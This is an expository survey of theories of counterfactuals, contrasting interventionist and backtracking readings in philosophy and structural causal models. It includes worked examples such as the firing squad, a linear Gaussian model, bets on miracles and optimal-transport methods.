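Some antecedents need more than a microscopic change. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday while everyone in the line of succession was in town, it seems that the United States would have had no president. But the comet would have had to travel there, and astronomers would probably have seen it in time for an evacuation. Dorr says we can either accept that the original judgment was wrong, or hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers saw, and suppose that unlikely movements of air molecules deflected the comet's light from their telescopes. The second option keeps both the laws and the judgment, but the world it describes is almost as strange as one with a miracle.

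Keeping the laws of physics is also different from keeping the equations of a causal model. In the firing squad example, if A had not shot, Dorr's view allows that this could be because a microscopic difference made A's nerve fail. The captain would still have signalled, B would still have shot, and the prisoner would still have died, which is the interventionist answer. A's failure to shoot would break the equation A := C without breaking any law of physics. To get the same result without breaking an equation, a modeller would have to add a background variable for A's nerve. Dorr's argument therefore supports backtracking to small, local causes, but does not generally support changing a large shared cause such as the court's order.

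### Loewer's branching histories

Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, uses similar physics to explain why the future seems to depend on the present so much more than the past does. He builds on the work of David Albert, whose account Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, calls the most influential explanation of this asymmetry. Loewer adds two laws to the dynamical laws, L. The Past Hypothesis (PH) says that the universe began in a certain macrostate of very low entropy. A macrostate is a description in terms of large-scale quantities such as temperature and density, which many arrangements of particles can satisfy. The other law, PROB, assigns a uniform probability distribution to the microscopic states compatible with that beginning. Together they give the probability of B given A:

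P(B | A) = PROB(B | A & PH & L)

Under deterministic laws, a single microscopic history never branches, but large-scale history does, because many microscopic histories pass through the same macrostate and then diverge. It branches mostly towards the future, because every history must have the same low-entropy beginning and no comparable condition constrains how histories end.

Frisch, a critic of the account, states its central counterfactuals in the form "If I were to decide D then the probability of E would ...". Such a claim is true when p = P(E | M & D), where M is the macrostate of the world at the time of the decision. Different decisions correspond to slightly different microscopic states, each of which evolves forward under the unbroken laws. The large-scale future can depend heavily on the decision, but the records in M allow little variation in the large-scale past.

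The Past Hypothesis rules out Elga's world, in which the egg starts as rotten slime, because that world does not begin in the right macrostate. Loewer thinks that adding the hypothesis to Lewis's ranking would not be enough. There are probably a few worlds with the right beginning in which Nixon presses the button, nothing records it, and a second tiny miracle returns history to its actual course. On Lewis's theory, one such world could make "there would have been a holocaust" false. If counterfactuals depend on probabilities instead, such worlds are too improbable to matter.

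Relying on records also has an odd result. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no trace in the present macrostate. On Albert's and Loewer's account, it is then very likely that if you had raised your arm, Atlantis would never have existed. Dorr avoids this by holding fixed the approximate course of history up to some time shortly before the antecedent, not just the present macrostate and the beginning of history. But this builds the direction of time into the rule for evaluating counterfactuals, whereas Loewer set out to explain it.

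### Influence over the past

The main objection to keeping the laws fixed is that it seems to give people influence over the past. It implies that if you had blinked a moment ago, the early universe would have been different, but surely nobody can affect it by blinking.

Dorr replies that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation, and that Lewis cannot consistently say otherwise, because his transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present. Lewis could avoid this only by keeping history exactly the same until the time of the antecedent. Suppose you were in your kitchen until one o'clock. If you had started driving at noon, and history had been the same until then, you would have had to jump instantly from the kitchen to the car, and further miracles would have been needed to keep you from being surprised.

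Even those miracles would not preserve the link between dependence and causation. Suppose a camera was filming the kitchen. To hide the jump, a miracle at noon would have to alter the recording to show an empty kitchen at 11:59. The later contents of the recording would then depend on your not driving off at noon. But your not driving off did not cause the camera to have recorded you a minute earlier. Your earlier decision to stay at home caused both.

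Dorr also points out that the changes in the distant past are microscopic. On many accounts, the direction of causation comes from large-scale patterns and may not extend to the positions of individual particles. The past's dependence on present actions is therefore much less alarming than an ability to prevent the Norman Conquest would be. This is less reassuring if something you care about depends on the exact microscopic past, such as the outcome of a bet on it.

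### Bets on the laws and on the past

Causal decision theory tells people to choose the act that they expect would bring about the best outcome. In the version that Gallow uses, the value of an act x is

U(x) = Σ Pr(x □→ o) · D(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here x □→ o means "if you were to do x, the outcome would be o", Pr is your degree of belief, and D(o) is how desirable the outcome is. What the theory recommends therefore depends on which counterfactuals are true.

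Gallow adapts two decisions from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In both, you are certain that the laws are deterministic. In the bet on a miracle, you are also certain that there are no miracles, meaning that no law is ever broken. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. In the bet on the past, you are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet *a* pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise, and bet *b* pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. In both cases, it seems obvious that you should take *a*.

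Causal decision theory combined with Lewis's view recommends *b* in the bet on a miracle. If you take *a*, you win $10, but if you had taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take *b*, you win $1, but if you had taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Either way, *b* comes out a dollar ahead. Dorr uses a similar example of Ahmed's as an argument against Lewis. But a view that keeps the laws fixed gives the same bad advice in the bet on the past, since on that view the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently.

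Dorr's point about complexity offers a partial defence. The bet must describe the initial conditions in a way that could have been false. If it describes them only as "what they actually are", then *a* pays $10 whatever happens, and the puzzle disappears. No human bettor could grasp a physical description exact enough to settle your choice, whereas people do have beliefs about simple laws. This makes the bet on the past much more far-fetched than the bet on a miracle, but it does not make *b* the right choice for someone who did know the initial conditions.

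### Gallow's third way

Gallow wants to accept both that no law would have been broken and that the initial conditions would have been the same. To do this, Gallow evaluates counterfactuals by changing causal models, as Pearl does, but applies a strict test of which models are correct. The variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. Each equation must remain true in all nearby possibilities in which its inputs vary. The model must also include every influence its variables have on each other.

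For the bet on a miracle, let A = 1 if you choose *a*, let M = 1 if there is a miracle, and let W be your winnings in dollars:

W := 10·A·(1 − M) + 11·(1 − A)·M + (1 − A)·(1 − M)

In fact A = 1 and M = 0. If your choice does not influence M, then changing A to 0 leaves M at 0, and bet *b* would have paid $1. Causal decision theory now recommends *a*.

Gallow argues that your choice has no such influence, whether or not the nearby possibilities all keep the laws. If they do, M is 0 in every one of them, so your choice makes no difference to it. If they contain small miracles, so do the ones in which you still choose *a* but in a slightly different way. You also choose *a* in the actual world, which has no miracle, so your choice does not determine whether there is one. The same reasoning, with the two cases swapped, shows that your choice has no influence on the initial conditions. The argument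 relies on Gallow's stipulation that slightly different ways of doing what you actually did count as nearby.

No correct model can include your choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together. If the initial conditions were *c* and no law was broken, you must have chosen *a*, so the three variables cannot vary independently. "There would have been no miracle" is true in one model and "the initial conditions would have been *c*" is true in another, but no model makes both true. This is how Gallow gives up Closure.

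A bet on both propositions together tests whether this escapes the dilemma. Bet *a* now pays $10 if there are no miracles *and* the initial conditions were c, and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. On both Lewis's view and Dorr's, at least one of the two propositions would have been false if you had chosen differently, so causal decision theory recommends *b*, whereas Gallow's semantics gives no answer.

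| View of counterfactuals | Bet on a miracle | Bet on the past | Bet on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: a law would have been broken | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| Dorr: the past would have been different | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| Gallow: neither | *a* | *a* | no verdict |

Gallow thinks silence is reasonable here because it is unclear what you should do. You control neither the laws nor the initial conditions, but it does not follow that you have no control over their conjunction. Gallow compares a coin that you could have tossed but did not. You had no control over whether it would land heads or over whether it would land tails, but you did control whether it landed at all. But Dorr notes that this kind of example works only if there is no fact about which way the untossed coin would have landed, which Lewis would accept but Stalnaker would not.

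The combined bet also resembles the separate ones more closely than Gallow allows. In all three, you are certain that the proposition you are betting on is true, so you are certain that *a* will pay $10 and *b* will pay $1. If that certainty made *a* the obvious choice in the first two bets, it should do the same in the third. Gallow's theory can handle each horn of the dilemma separately, but not a decision that depends on both.

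## How a backtracking counterfactual is computed

When several alternative backgrounds would make an antecedent true, the backtracking answer depends on how much weight each one gets. Khoo and Dorr describe in words which alternative histories count, while von Kügelgen and colleagues assign these weights with a probability distribution. After the modeller chooses the distribution, the rest is ordinary probability theory.

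### Pairs of backgrounds

The calculation needs a structural causal model, a distribution P(U) over its background variables, and the backtracking conditional P_B(U* | U), which gives the probability of each alternative background u* if the actual one is u. The modeller chooses the conditional before taking account of any facts about the case. Multiplying the two distributions gives the probability of each pair of backgrounds, one actual and one alternative:

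P_B(u*, u) = P(u) · P_B(u* | u)

The equations are the same in both worlds, so a pair of backgrounds settles everything that happens in both. To find the probability that Z is z in the actual world and Y is y* in the alternative one, we add up the pairs that produce this combination:

P_B(y*, z) = Σ P_B(u*, u), summed over every pair for which Y(u*) = y* and Z(u) = z

Suppose we know that Z = z and ask what Y would have been if X had been x*. The computation again has three steps, but it omits Pearl's "action" step because no equation changes.

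1. **Cross-world abduction.** Discard every pair that conflicts with the facts or with the antecedent, and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1. For the remaining pairs, P_B(u*, u | x*, z) = P_B(u*, u) / P_B(x*, z).
2. **Marginalisation.** For each alternative background, add up its probability over all the actual backgrounds it might go with: P_B(u* | x*, z) = Σ P_B(u*, u | x*, z), summed over u.
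3. **Prediction.** Run the unchanged equations on the alternative backgrounds: P_B(y* | x*, z) = Σ P_B(u* | x*, z), summed over every u* for which Y(u*) = y*.

The antecedent enters in the first step, as though someone had observed it in the alternative world. It therefore carries information about its own causes, which an intervention rules out. (For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.)

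A firing squad with two background variables shows the steps on a small scale. Besides the court's decision U, let N be 1 if A's nerve holds and 0 if it fails, and let A shoot only if the captain signals and A's nerve holds. A did shoot, so the actual background is U = 1 and N = 1. Suppose the modeller thinks that the court's decision would differ with probability c and the state of A's nerve with probability n, independently of each other. If A had not shot, three alternative backgrounds are left:

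- no order and a steady nerve, with weight c(1 − n);
- an order and a failed nerve, with weight (1 − c)n;
- no order and a failed nerve, with weight cn.

B shoots whenever there is an order, so the prisoner lives only if there is none. The probability of no order is c / (c + n − cn). If c and n are both 0.1, this is about 0.53. If c is 0.01 and n is still 0.1, it falls to 0.09, which is close to the interventionist answer that the prisoner would have died anyway. If c is 0.1 and n is 0.01, it rises to 0.92, which is close to the backtracking answer in the basic model.

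### The linear example

The main worked example in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* uses numbers instead of yes-or-no events:

X := U_X
Y := X + U_Y
Z := X + Y + U_Z

The three background variables are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and asks what X and Z would have been had Y been 3. The observed values determine all three background variables: U_X = 1, U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1, and U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.

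An intervention replaces the equation for Y with the constant 3. X is upstream of Y and stays at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Backtracking keeps Y := X + U_Y, so X and U_Y must now add up to 3 instead of 2. Infinitely many combinations do this. If U_Z stays at −1, three simple ones are:

- U_Y alone rises, from 1 to 2. Then X is still 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.
- U_X alone rises, from 1 to 2. Then X = 2 and Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.
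- Each rises by half, to 1.5. Then X = 1.5 and Z = 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5.

The result depends on which exogenous variables change, because X affects Z directly as well as through Y. If only U_Y changes, the result agrees with the intervention, because U_Y influences the rest of the model only through Y. U_Y has the same role here as A's nerve in the firing squad example.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among the routes with a Gaussian backtracking conditional. Each alternative background variable has a normal distribution centred on its actual value, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². A larger variance means that the modeller thinks the variable could more easily have been different. The antecedent forces U_Y* = 3 − U_X*, so the weight of each candidate value of U_X* is proportional to

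exp{ −(U_X* − 1)² / 2σ_X² − (2 − U_X*)² / 2σ_Y² }

The first term penalises a change in U_X and the second a change in U_Y. Together they form another normal curve. Writing r for the variance ratio σ_X²/σ_Y², its centre gives

mean of X* = 1 + r/(1 + r)
mean of Z* = 3 + r/(1 + r)

| Variance ratio r | Mean of X* | Mean of Z* | Where most of the change falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 3 | U_Y |
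| 1/4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | mostly U_Y |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | equally on both |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | mostly U_X |
| very large | 2 | 4 | U_X |

Multiplying all the variances by the same number changes the spread around these means but not the means themselves. The variance of X* is σ_X²/(1 + r). The variance of Z* is larger by σ_Z² because U_Z may also vary, even though changing U_Z cannot help make Y equal 3. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) removes this irrelevant uncertainty by restricting the scope, the set of background variables that may differ.

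P(U) does not affect the answer in this example, because the observation identifies the actual background exactly. The answer depends only on the equations and the modeller's choice of r.

### What to ask of a backtracking conditional

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest three properties that a backtracking conditional might have, without making any of them compulsory. The first is closeness: whatever the actual background u is, the most probable alternative should be u itself. Symmetry requires that moving from u to u* be as probable as moving from u* to u, so that P_B(u* | u) = P_B(u | u*). A conditional is decomposable if each alternative background variable depends only on its own actual counterpart:

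P_B(u* | u) = P_B(u₁* | u₁) · P_B(u₂* | u₂) · … · P_B(uₘ* | uₘ)

Decomposability suits models whose background variables start out independent. In such models, it also ensures that if a background variable influences neither the antecedent nor the evidence, learning about them doesn't change that variable's distribution in either world.

One way to get these properties is to start from a distance d between backgrounds and make P_B(u* | u) proportional to exp{−d(u*, u)}. The Gaussian conditional is of this kind, and it has all three. (Distance alone does not guarantee symmetry. If a background variable has a limited range, a value at the edge has fewer neighbours than one in the middle, so the rescaling differs between them.)

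The paper also states that symmetry is equivalent to the alternative backgrounds having the same overall distribution as the actual ones. Its own Gaussian conditional is a counterexample. U_X has variance 1, and U_X* adds to it an independent departure with variance σ_X², so U_X* has variance 1 + σ_X² and the alternative worlds are more extreme, on average, than the actual ones. The two distributions do match if symmetry means that the joint probability P_B(u*, u) stays the same when u and u* are swapped. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) defines symmetry this way.

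Joint symmetry can conflict with closeness. Suppose each alternative background variable has a normal distribution with mean ρu and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ lies between 0 and 1. This conditional is jointly symmetric, but the most probable alternative to u is ρu, which is closer to the background mean of 0 than u is. In the linear example, the mean of X* is 1.5 and the mean of Z* is 4.5 − ρ. As ρ approaches 1, the mean of Z* approaches 3.5, the same value as under the Gaussian conditional with equal variances. At ρ = 0, the actual background has no influence, and the mean of Z* is 4.5, which is also the mean of Z among all cases in which Y is 3.

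Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow that extreme, in which P_B(u* | u) = P(u*), as well as compromises in which P_B(u* | u) is proportional to P(u*)^α · exp{−βd(u*, u)}. Here α sets how much it matters that an alternative is common, and β sets how much it matters that it is close to the facts. Symmetry is not appropriate for every question. Park and colleagues imagine asking whether a patient would have survived if the healthcare system had collapsed. In their example, 90% of patients survive in the actual world and about 60% in the alternative one, so the two distributions should differ.

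### Antecedents that no background can produce

An intervention can give a variable any value it is able to take, but backtracking can only use combinations of values that some background produces under the model's equations. If the model contains the equation Y := X, no background makes Y differ from X. Likewise, no background in the basic firing squad makes the antecedent "if A had not shot but B had" true, since both men shoot exactly when the captain signals. Such an antecedent is infeasible. No pair of backgrounds remains after the first step of the calculation, so P_B(x*, z) is 0 and the rescaling would require dividing by zero. The backtracking counterfactual therefore has no defined probability, whereas the interventionist answer is that B's shot would have killed the prisoner.

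An antecedent can also be infeasible because the modeller has ruled out the backgrounds that would produce it. In the linear example, if only U_Z may change, Y remains 1 + 1 = 2 and cannot be 3, as de Aguas and Jullum point out. The modeller can fix this by letting more variables differ. If the equations themselves exclude the antecedent, the modeller has to add a background variable, such as A's nerve, or allow some equations to break, as several proposals that combine the two readings do.

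Some antecedents are feasible only if the change starts well upstream. A ten-variable model in Liu and colleagues' experiments contains the equation

X₈ := log(1 + X₆²) + X₇/(1 + X₅²) + cos U₈

With the observed values of X₅, X₆ and X₇, the first two terms add up to about 5.35. A cosine is never more than 1, so no value of U₈ can bring X₈ above about 6.35. To work out what would have happened if X₈ had been 10, an intervention simply sets X₈ to 10, regardless of this limit. Backtracking has to change the upstream variables until the first two terms are large enough, and Liu and colleagues found backgrounds that do this. The limit is useful to someone who wants to know how a reading of 10 could have come about, but the intervention leaves it out.

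### Models that backtracking cannot tell apart

A model's solution function takes a background u and returns the values of all the other variables, obtained by solving the model's equations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models with the same background variables, P(U) and solution function give the same answer to every backtracking question, whatever conditional the modeller chooses.

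The formula for P_B(y*, z) adds up the probabilities of pairs of backgrounds, selected by the values that each background produces. The individual equations matter only because they determine those values. If two models produce the same values from every background, the formula selects the same pairs for both and gives the same sums. Every backtracking answer is computed from such sums, so the two models give the same answers. By contrast, an intervention replaces one equation and solves the others again, so its result depends on the individual equations themselves.

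Three models each have a single background variable U. In the first, X causes Y; in the second, Y causes X; and in the third, U causes both. In all three, X and Y both equal U.

| Equations | Y if X had been x′, by backtracking | Y under do(X = x′) | X under do(Y = y′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X := U, Y := X | x′ | x′ | U |
| Y := U, X := Y | x′ | U | y′ |
| X := U, Y := U | x′ | U | U |

Backtracking therefore cannot show whether changing X would change Y. It is sound to infer that if the barometer had been high, there would have been no storm, but forcing the barometer to read high would not have prevented the storm. Reiss noticed the same limitation in historians' counterfactuals, which do not distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that backtracking is of limited use for reasoning about interventions.

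In exchange, the modeller needs only the solution function and doesn't have to know which variable causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect this to make backtracking counterfactuals easier to establish from data. The advantage is limited, because nobody observes the background variables and so nobody observes the solution function either.

Two models can agree on every observation and experiment on X and Y and still give different counterfactuals. Let U_X and U_Y be fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let X := U_X. In the first model, Y := U_Y. In the second, Y equals U_Y when X is 0 and is its opposite when X is 1. In both models, Y is a fair coin whatever X is, so no observation or experiment on X and Y could distinguish them. Now suppose that X and Y were both 0, which means that both coins landed 0 in either model. Suppose also that if X had been 1, U_Y would have differed from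 its actual value with probability 0.1. Then Y would still have been 0 with probability 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. The interventionist counterfactuals also differ, giving Y = 0 in the first model and Y = 1 in the second.

Park and colleagues use no equations. They assign a probability directly to each combination of what happens in the actual world and what happens in the alternative one. In their example, a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Their table gives a probability of 0.01 that this student attends and passes in the alternative world, and 0.04 that the student attends and fails. If the student had attended, the chance of passing would have been 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. They need a separate table to calculate the chance of passing if someone had forced the student to attend, which is about 0.24 in their example. This approach makes the structure of a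 backtracking question very clear, but the modeller has to supply the whole link between the two worlds.

### Moving the whole distribution

In the linear example, the evidence identifies the background exactly, but often it doesn't. For instance, if Y := U² and Y is 1, then U may be 1 or −1. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a method for such cases that does not require a backtracking conditional in advance.

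They begin with μ, the distribution over backgrounds that remains once the evidence is in. They then find the feasible set, which contains every background that makes the antecedent true under the unchanged equations. Many distributions fit inside this set, and they choose the one closest to μ. To measure closeness they use a quantity from the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability around:

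W₂²(μ, q) = the smallest possible average of ‖u − u*‖², over all ways of pairing μ with q

The optimal plan moves each background that might be the actual one to the nearest point of the feasible set, since no background can reach the set by a shorter route. In the linear example, the point (1, 1, −1) moves to (1.5, 1.5, −1), which gives Z = 3.5. The Gaussian answer with equal variances has the same centre, but here there is no spread around it.

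A second version of the method requires the alternative background variables to be independent of one another, as the actual ones were before any evidence came in. The difference shows in this model:

X₁ := U₁
X₂ := X₁² + X₁U₂ + U₂²
X₃ := X₁X₂ + U₃

The observed values are 0, 1 and 1, so U₁ = 0 and U₃ = 1, while U₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose X₂ had been 2. Without the independence requirement, (U₁, U₂) moves from (0, 1) to about (0.19, 1.31), or from (0, −1) to about (−0.19, −1.31). X₃ would then have been 1.37 or 0.63, with equal probability. But U₁* and U₂* always have the same sign, so they are not independent. With the requirement, U₁ stays at 0, U₂ moves to √2 or −√2, and X₃ stays at 1. The requirement raises the average squared displacement from 0.132 to 0.172.

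Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring independence may lead to implausible outcomes, but they acknowledge that dependence is not an error in itself, since learning about a common effect normally makes its causes dependent. In the firing squad with the nerve variable, if A had not shot despite an order, A's nerve must have failed. If the order and A's nerve had to remain independent, the modeller would have to conclude either that the court certainly gave no order or that A's nerve certainly failed, because otherwise there would be some chance that the court gave an order and A's nerve held, in which case A would have shot. Requiring independence makes sense for describing a new population with independent sources of variation, but it is hard to justify for a question about a single past event.

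Liu and colleagues tested both versions on four artificial models with known equations. The table gives the average squared displacement of the background. The results for the independent version come from the solver that enforces the antecedent most strictly.

| Model | Dependence allowed | Independence required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, nonlinear | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| 6 variables, with jumps and kinks | 1.435 | 1.480 |
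| 6 variables, polynomial | 0.287 | 0.714 |
| 10 variables, nonlinear | 0.795 | 0.798 |

The small differences are not evidence that requiring independence increases the minimum displacement, because the solver for the unrestricted version met the antecedent only approximately, which makes its displacements look too small. For the model with jumps and kinks, Liu and colleagues show that the exact minimum is 1.480 with or without independence. In the five-variable model, the exact minimum without independence is also about 0.251. The polynomial model is the only one in which independence clearly increases the displacement, by a factor of about two and a half. That larger displacement is the best the solver found, not a proven minimum. In the ten-variable model, two other solvers for the independent version stopped at about 1.25, well above 0.798.

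They also compared backtracking with interventions. In the five-variable model, producing the intervention's result without changing any equation would take a displacement of 0.422. They report that backtracking needs 43% less, or about 40% less if one uses the exact minimum. It needs less because it can spread a change over several causes, while reproducing an intervention puts the whole change on the background variables of the altered quantities. In the polynomial model, cases where the variables' own equations could not have produced the intervention's result made up 12% of the probability. In the ten-variable model, where X₈ had to be 10, such cases made up 100%.

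Liu and colleagues prove that each of their solutions matches some backtracking conditional, so their method fits loosely within von Kügelgen and colleagues' earlier framework. In that framework the modeller fixes one conditional before seeing the facts, whereas in Liu and colleagues' method the conditional may change with every observation and question. The proof would also work for any other distribution over feasible backgrounds, so it gives no particular reason to prefer the one with the smallest displacement.

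### What the data leave open

Minimal displacement requires choosing a distance instead of a conditional, and that distance depends on the units of unobserved variables. Suppose a second modeller writes the first equation of the linear example as X := 2V, with V = U_X/2. The two models describe the same system, but a given change in X now needs only half as large a change in the background variable. The smallest displacement therefore changes X more, giving X = 1.8 and Z = 3.8 instead of 1.5 and 3.5.

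Choosing a conditional directly makes just as much difference. In the three-variable model above, Liu and colleagues reduced the variance of a Gaussian conditional from 1 to 0.01, and the standard deviation of X₃ fell from 2.20 to 0.42. Changing the conditional's shape while keeping its variance at 0.5 had a smaller effect, and the standard deviation of X₃ ranged from 1.55 to 1.70.

De Aguas and Jullum found a similar sensitivity in a model fitted to real data. They trained a classifier on UCI Adult, a standard income dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they calculated the probability of a favourable one in the alternative world. They used a conditional with a parameter ρ, where 0 makes the two worlds independent and 1 makes them identical. With every background variable free to change, the average probability was 0.089 at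 ρ = 0 and 0.051 at ρ = 0.9.

They then asked how much one could say without any conditional, knowing only how people are distributed in each world separately. In 16 of 18 settings, among people whose prediction would have changed from unfavourable to favourable, the share who would have had at least a bachelor's degree could be anything from 0 to 1. Also knowing how many people's predictions would have changed in this way typically narrowed the range to a width of about 0.12, but the data do not provide that number because it links the two worlds.

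Machine learning still requires this choice. Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, train a network to predict backtracking counterfactuals from observational data without a causal graph. The network is trained on pairs of actual and counterfactual cases, and someone must decide how the backgrounds of the two cases are related before generating these pairs. If the data fit several models that give different answers, the network can at best learn an average of those answers.

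Interventionist counterfactuals have a related problem. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves that two populations can have identical observable data but differ in how a person's outcome with a treatment relates to the same person's outcome without it, and that the expected counterfactual outcome can then differ too. But a complete causal model, with its equations and P(U), determines every interventionist counterfactual, whereas a backtracking counterfactual also needs the conditional. More data can improve the estimate of P(U), but each case in a dataset has only one background, so the data can't show which alternative background should go with it. De Aguas and Jullum advise modellers either to justify their choice of conditional on scientific grounds or to report how the answer changes across a range of conditionals.

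## Proposals that combine the two readings

The philosopher James Woodward thinks there is no need to choose between the two readings, because they answer different questions. In a passage from *Causation with a Human Face* (2021) that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he describes the two kinds of counterfactual as "just different, with different truth conditions". He says that backtracking counterfactuals suit questions about how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different, as in diagnosis, while non-backtracking counterfactuals suit questions about whether one thing causes another.

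Some questions seem to need both readings. A historian who asks what would have happened if rifleman A had not shot may think that the court could have decided otherwise and that A could have disobeyed. Several formal proposals allow both kinds of change in one model.

### Changing the past as late as the laws allow

Eric Hiddleston's *A Causal Theory of Counterfactuals* (2005) lets the past vary, but only as much as the laws require. Fisher sets out the definitions. Hiddleston's laws may be probabilistic, and a direct cause counts as a positive influence on an outcome if its actual value made that outcome more probable. Hiddleston then compares the actual values of the variables with an altered set of values:

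- A variable is a *break* if its value changes although none of its positive influences do.
- A variable is *intact* if neither its value nor any of its positive influences change.

Hiddleston considers only alterations that make the antecedent true without violating a law, and selects those that leave the most intact among variables that are not effects of the antecedent and that contain the fewest breaks. Alterations are compared by set inclusion rather than by count, so one is ruled out only if another keeps everything it keeps and more, or lacks some of its breaks and adds none. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every selected alteration.

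In Hiddleston's example, Ben bets tails on a fair coin and it lands heads. It seems true that if he had bet heads, he would have won. Changing the bet is one break. The toss still takes place, and since it favoured neither side, having the coin land tails would be a second, unnecessary break. So the coin still lands heads and Ben wins. Morgenbesser used this kind of case against Lewis's ranking.

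In the basic firing squad the laws are deterministic, so A could have failed to shoot only if the court had not given the order, and the prisoner would have lived. If A instead obeys a signal only 90% of the time, A can fail to shoot while the order, the signal and B's shot all stay intact. Hiddleston's rule selects this later change, so the prisoner would still have died.

The result depends on how the modeller describes A's unreliability. If A's nerve is a separate variable, a failure of nerve leaves the order, the signal and B's shot unchanged, while cancelling the order leaves A's nerve unchanged. Neither set of unchanged variables contains the other, so the rule selects both alterations. It is therefore false that the prisoner would have died and false that he would have lived.

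A different problem arises when the antecedent is infeasible, meaning that no lawful alteration makes it true. There are then no alterations to select, so every counterfactual with that antecedent is vacuously true. For example, if A not shooting while B shoots is infeasible, then "If A had not shot but B had, the prisoner would have died" and "If A had not shot but B had, the prisoner would have lived" are both true.

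### Breaking a law only when necessary

Fisher keeps Hiddleston's method for antecedents that the laws allow and adds a rule for those that the laws exclude. Simply deleting as few laws as possible would make the result depend on how one writes the laws down.

Fisher imagines a hydrogen bomb between two straw huts, neither of which could survive an explosion. If the bomb had gone off and Hut 1 had somehow survived, it seems that Hut 2 would still have been destroyed. If there is a separate law for each hut, saying that an explosion destroys it, then deleting the law about Hut 1 gives this answer, because the law about Hut 2 remains. But if a single law says that an explosion destroys both huts, deleting it leaves no law to determine whether Hut 2 survives.

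Fisher compares sets of laws by what they entail rather than by how many sentences express them. Each law must link causes directly to their immediate effects, and the altered laws must allow the antecedent while preserving as much as possible of what the original laws entailed. Hiddleston's method then selects the smallest change of values. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every model that remains after both steps. When the original laws already allow the antecedent, no law has to be removed and the theory reduces to Hiddleston's.

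Under Fisher's rule, "if A had not shot but B had" could come about through two equally small violations. Either A ignored a signal, or B shot without one. The prisoner dies in both cases, but the rule does not determine whether the captain signalled. If we intervene on both riflemen instead, the prisoner still dies and the captain still signals.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe Fisher's theory as backtracking where possible and using as few interventions as necessary. However, Fisher's way of breaking a law can remove less than an intervention would. Suppose explosions always cause both a flash and a bang, and nothing else causes either. If we then imagine a cannon flashing without a bang, Fisher can give up the law that every explosion makes a bang and keep the law that only explosions make bangs. An intervention on the bang would remove both laws.

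### Copying or redrawing the background

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, use probabilities instead of a rule for selecting the smallest change. They designed their model to describe how people reason. Each background variable either keeps its actual value or takes a new value at random:

P_B(uⱼ* | uⱼ) = s · [uⱼ* = uⱼ] + (1 − s) · P(uⱼ*)

The square bracket equals 1 if the two values are the same and 0 otherwise. The stability, s, is a number between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the two worlds have the same background, while at s = 0, the actual background has no influence on the alternative one.

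The model also lets one treat the antecedent either as an intervention or as something observed in the alternative world. Pearl's account is the special case in which s = 1 and the antecedent is an intervention.

In their example, cooking bacon can set off a smoke alarm. Bacon is cooking with probability 0.9, and when it is, air currents carry enough smoke to the alarm to set it off with probability 0.9. Today bacon was cooking and the alarm went off. If the alarm had not gone off, would bacon still have been cooking?

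When s is 0.5, each of the two background variables has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 of keeping its actual value. If somebody had disabled the alarm, its silence would not be evidence about the bacon, so the probability of bacon would be 0.95. If the alarm had been silent without being disabled, there would have been no bacon, or different air currents, or both. The probability of bacon would then be (0.95 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.49. When s is 1, this second probability is undefined, because a working alarm cannot be silent if the background is unchanged.

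Lucas and Kemp deliberately consider worlds that differ from ours more than they need to. They cite Bennett's example of a person with four siblings. If only the smallest change counted, having more siblings would have to mean having exactly five, but six also seems possible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that, in Lucas and Kemp's account, each background variable either keeps its actual value or takes a new one that doesn't depend on it, so values close to the actual one get no special weight. This matters mainly for quantities such as income.

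### Turning interventions into background changes

Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, proposes that an intervention should change background variables instead of equations. A change to the actual values of some background variables is an "exogenous intervention" for A if it makes A true and no part of the change would be enough alone. "If A, then C" is true if C holds after every exogenous intervention for A.

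This definition works for any antecedent that some background makes true, including antecedents with "or". It also preserves modus ponens, because an antecedent that is already true requires no change. But the resulting logic is weaker than Lewis's. Imagine three switches, all off. Light 1 comes on if switch 1 or 2 is on, and light 2 if switch 2 or 3 is on. If light 2 were on, switch 1 would still be off, and light 1 might be on. On Lewis's theory, this implies that if both lights were on, switch 1 would be off. On Vandenburgh's theory that conclusion is false, since turning on switches 1 and 3 is a minimal way to light both.

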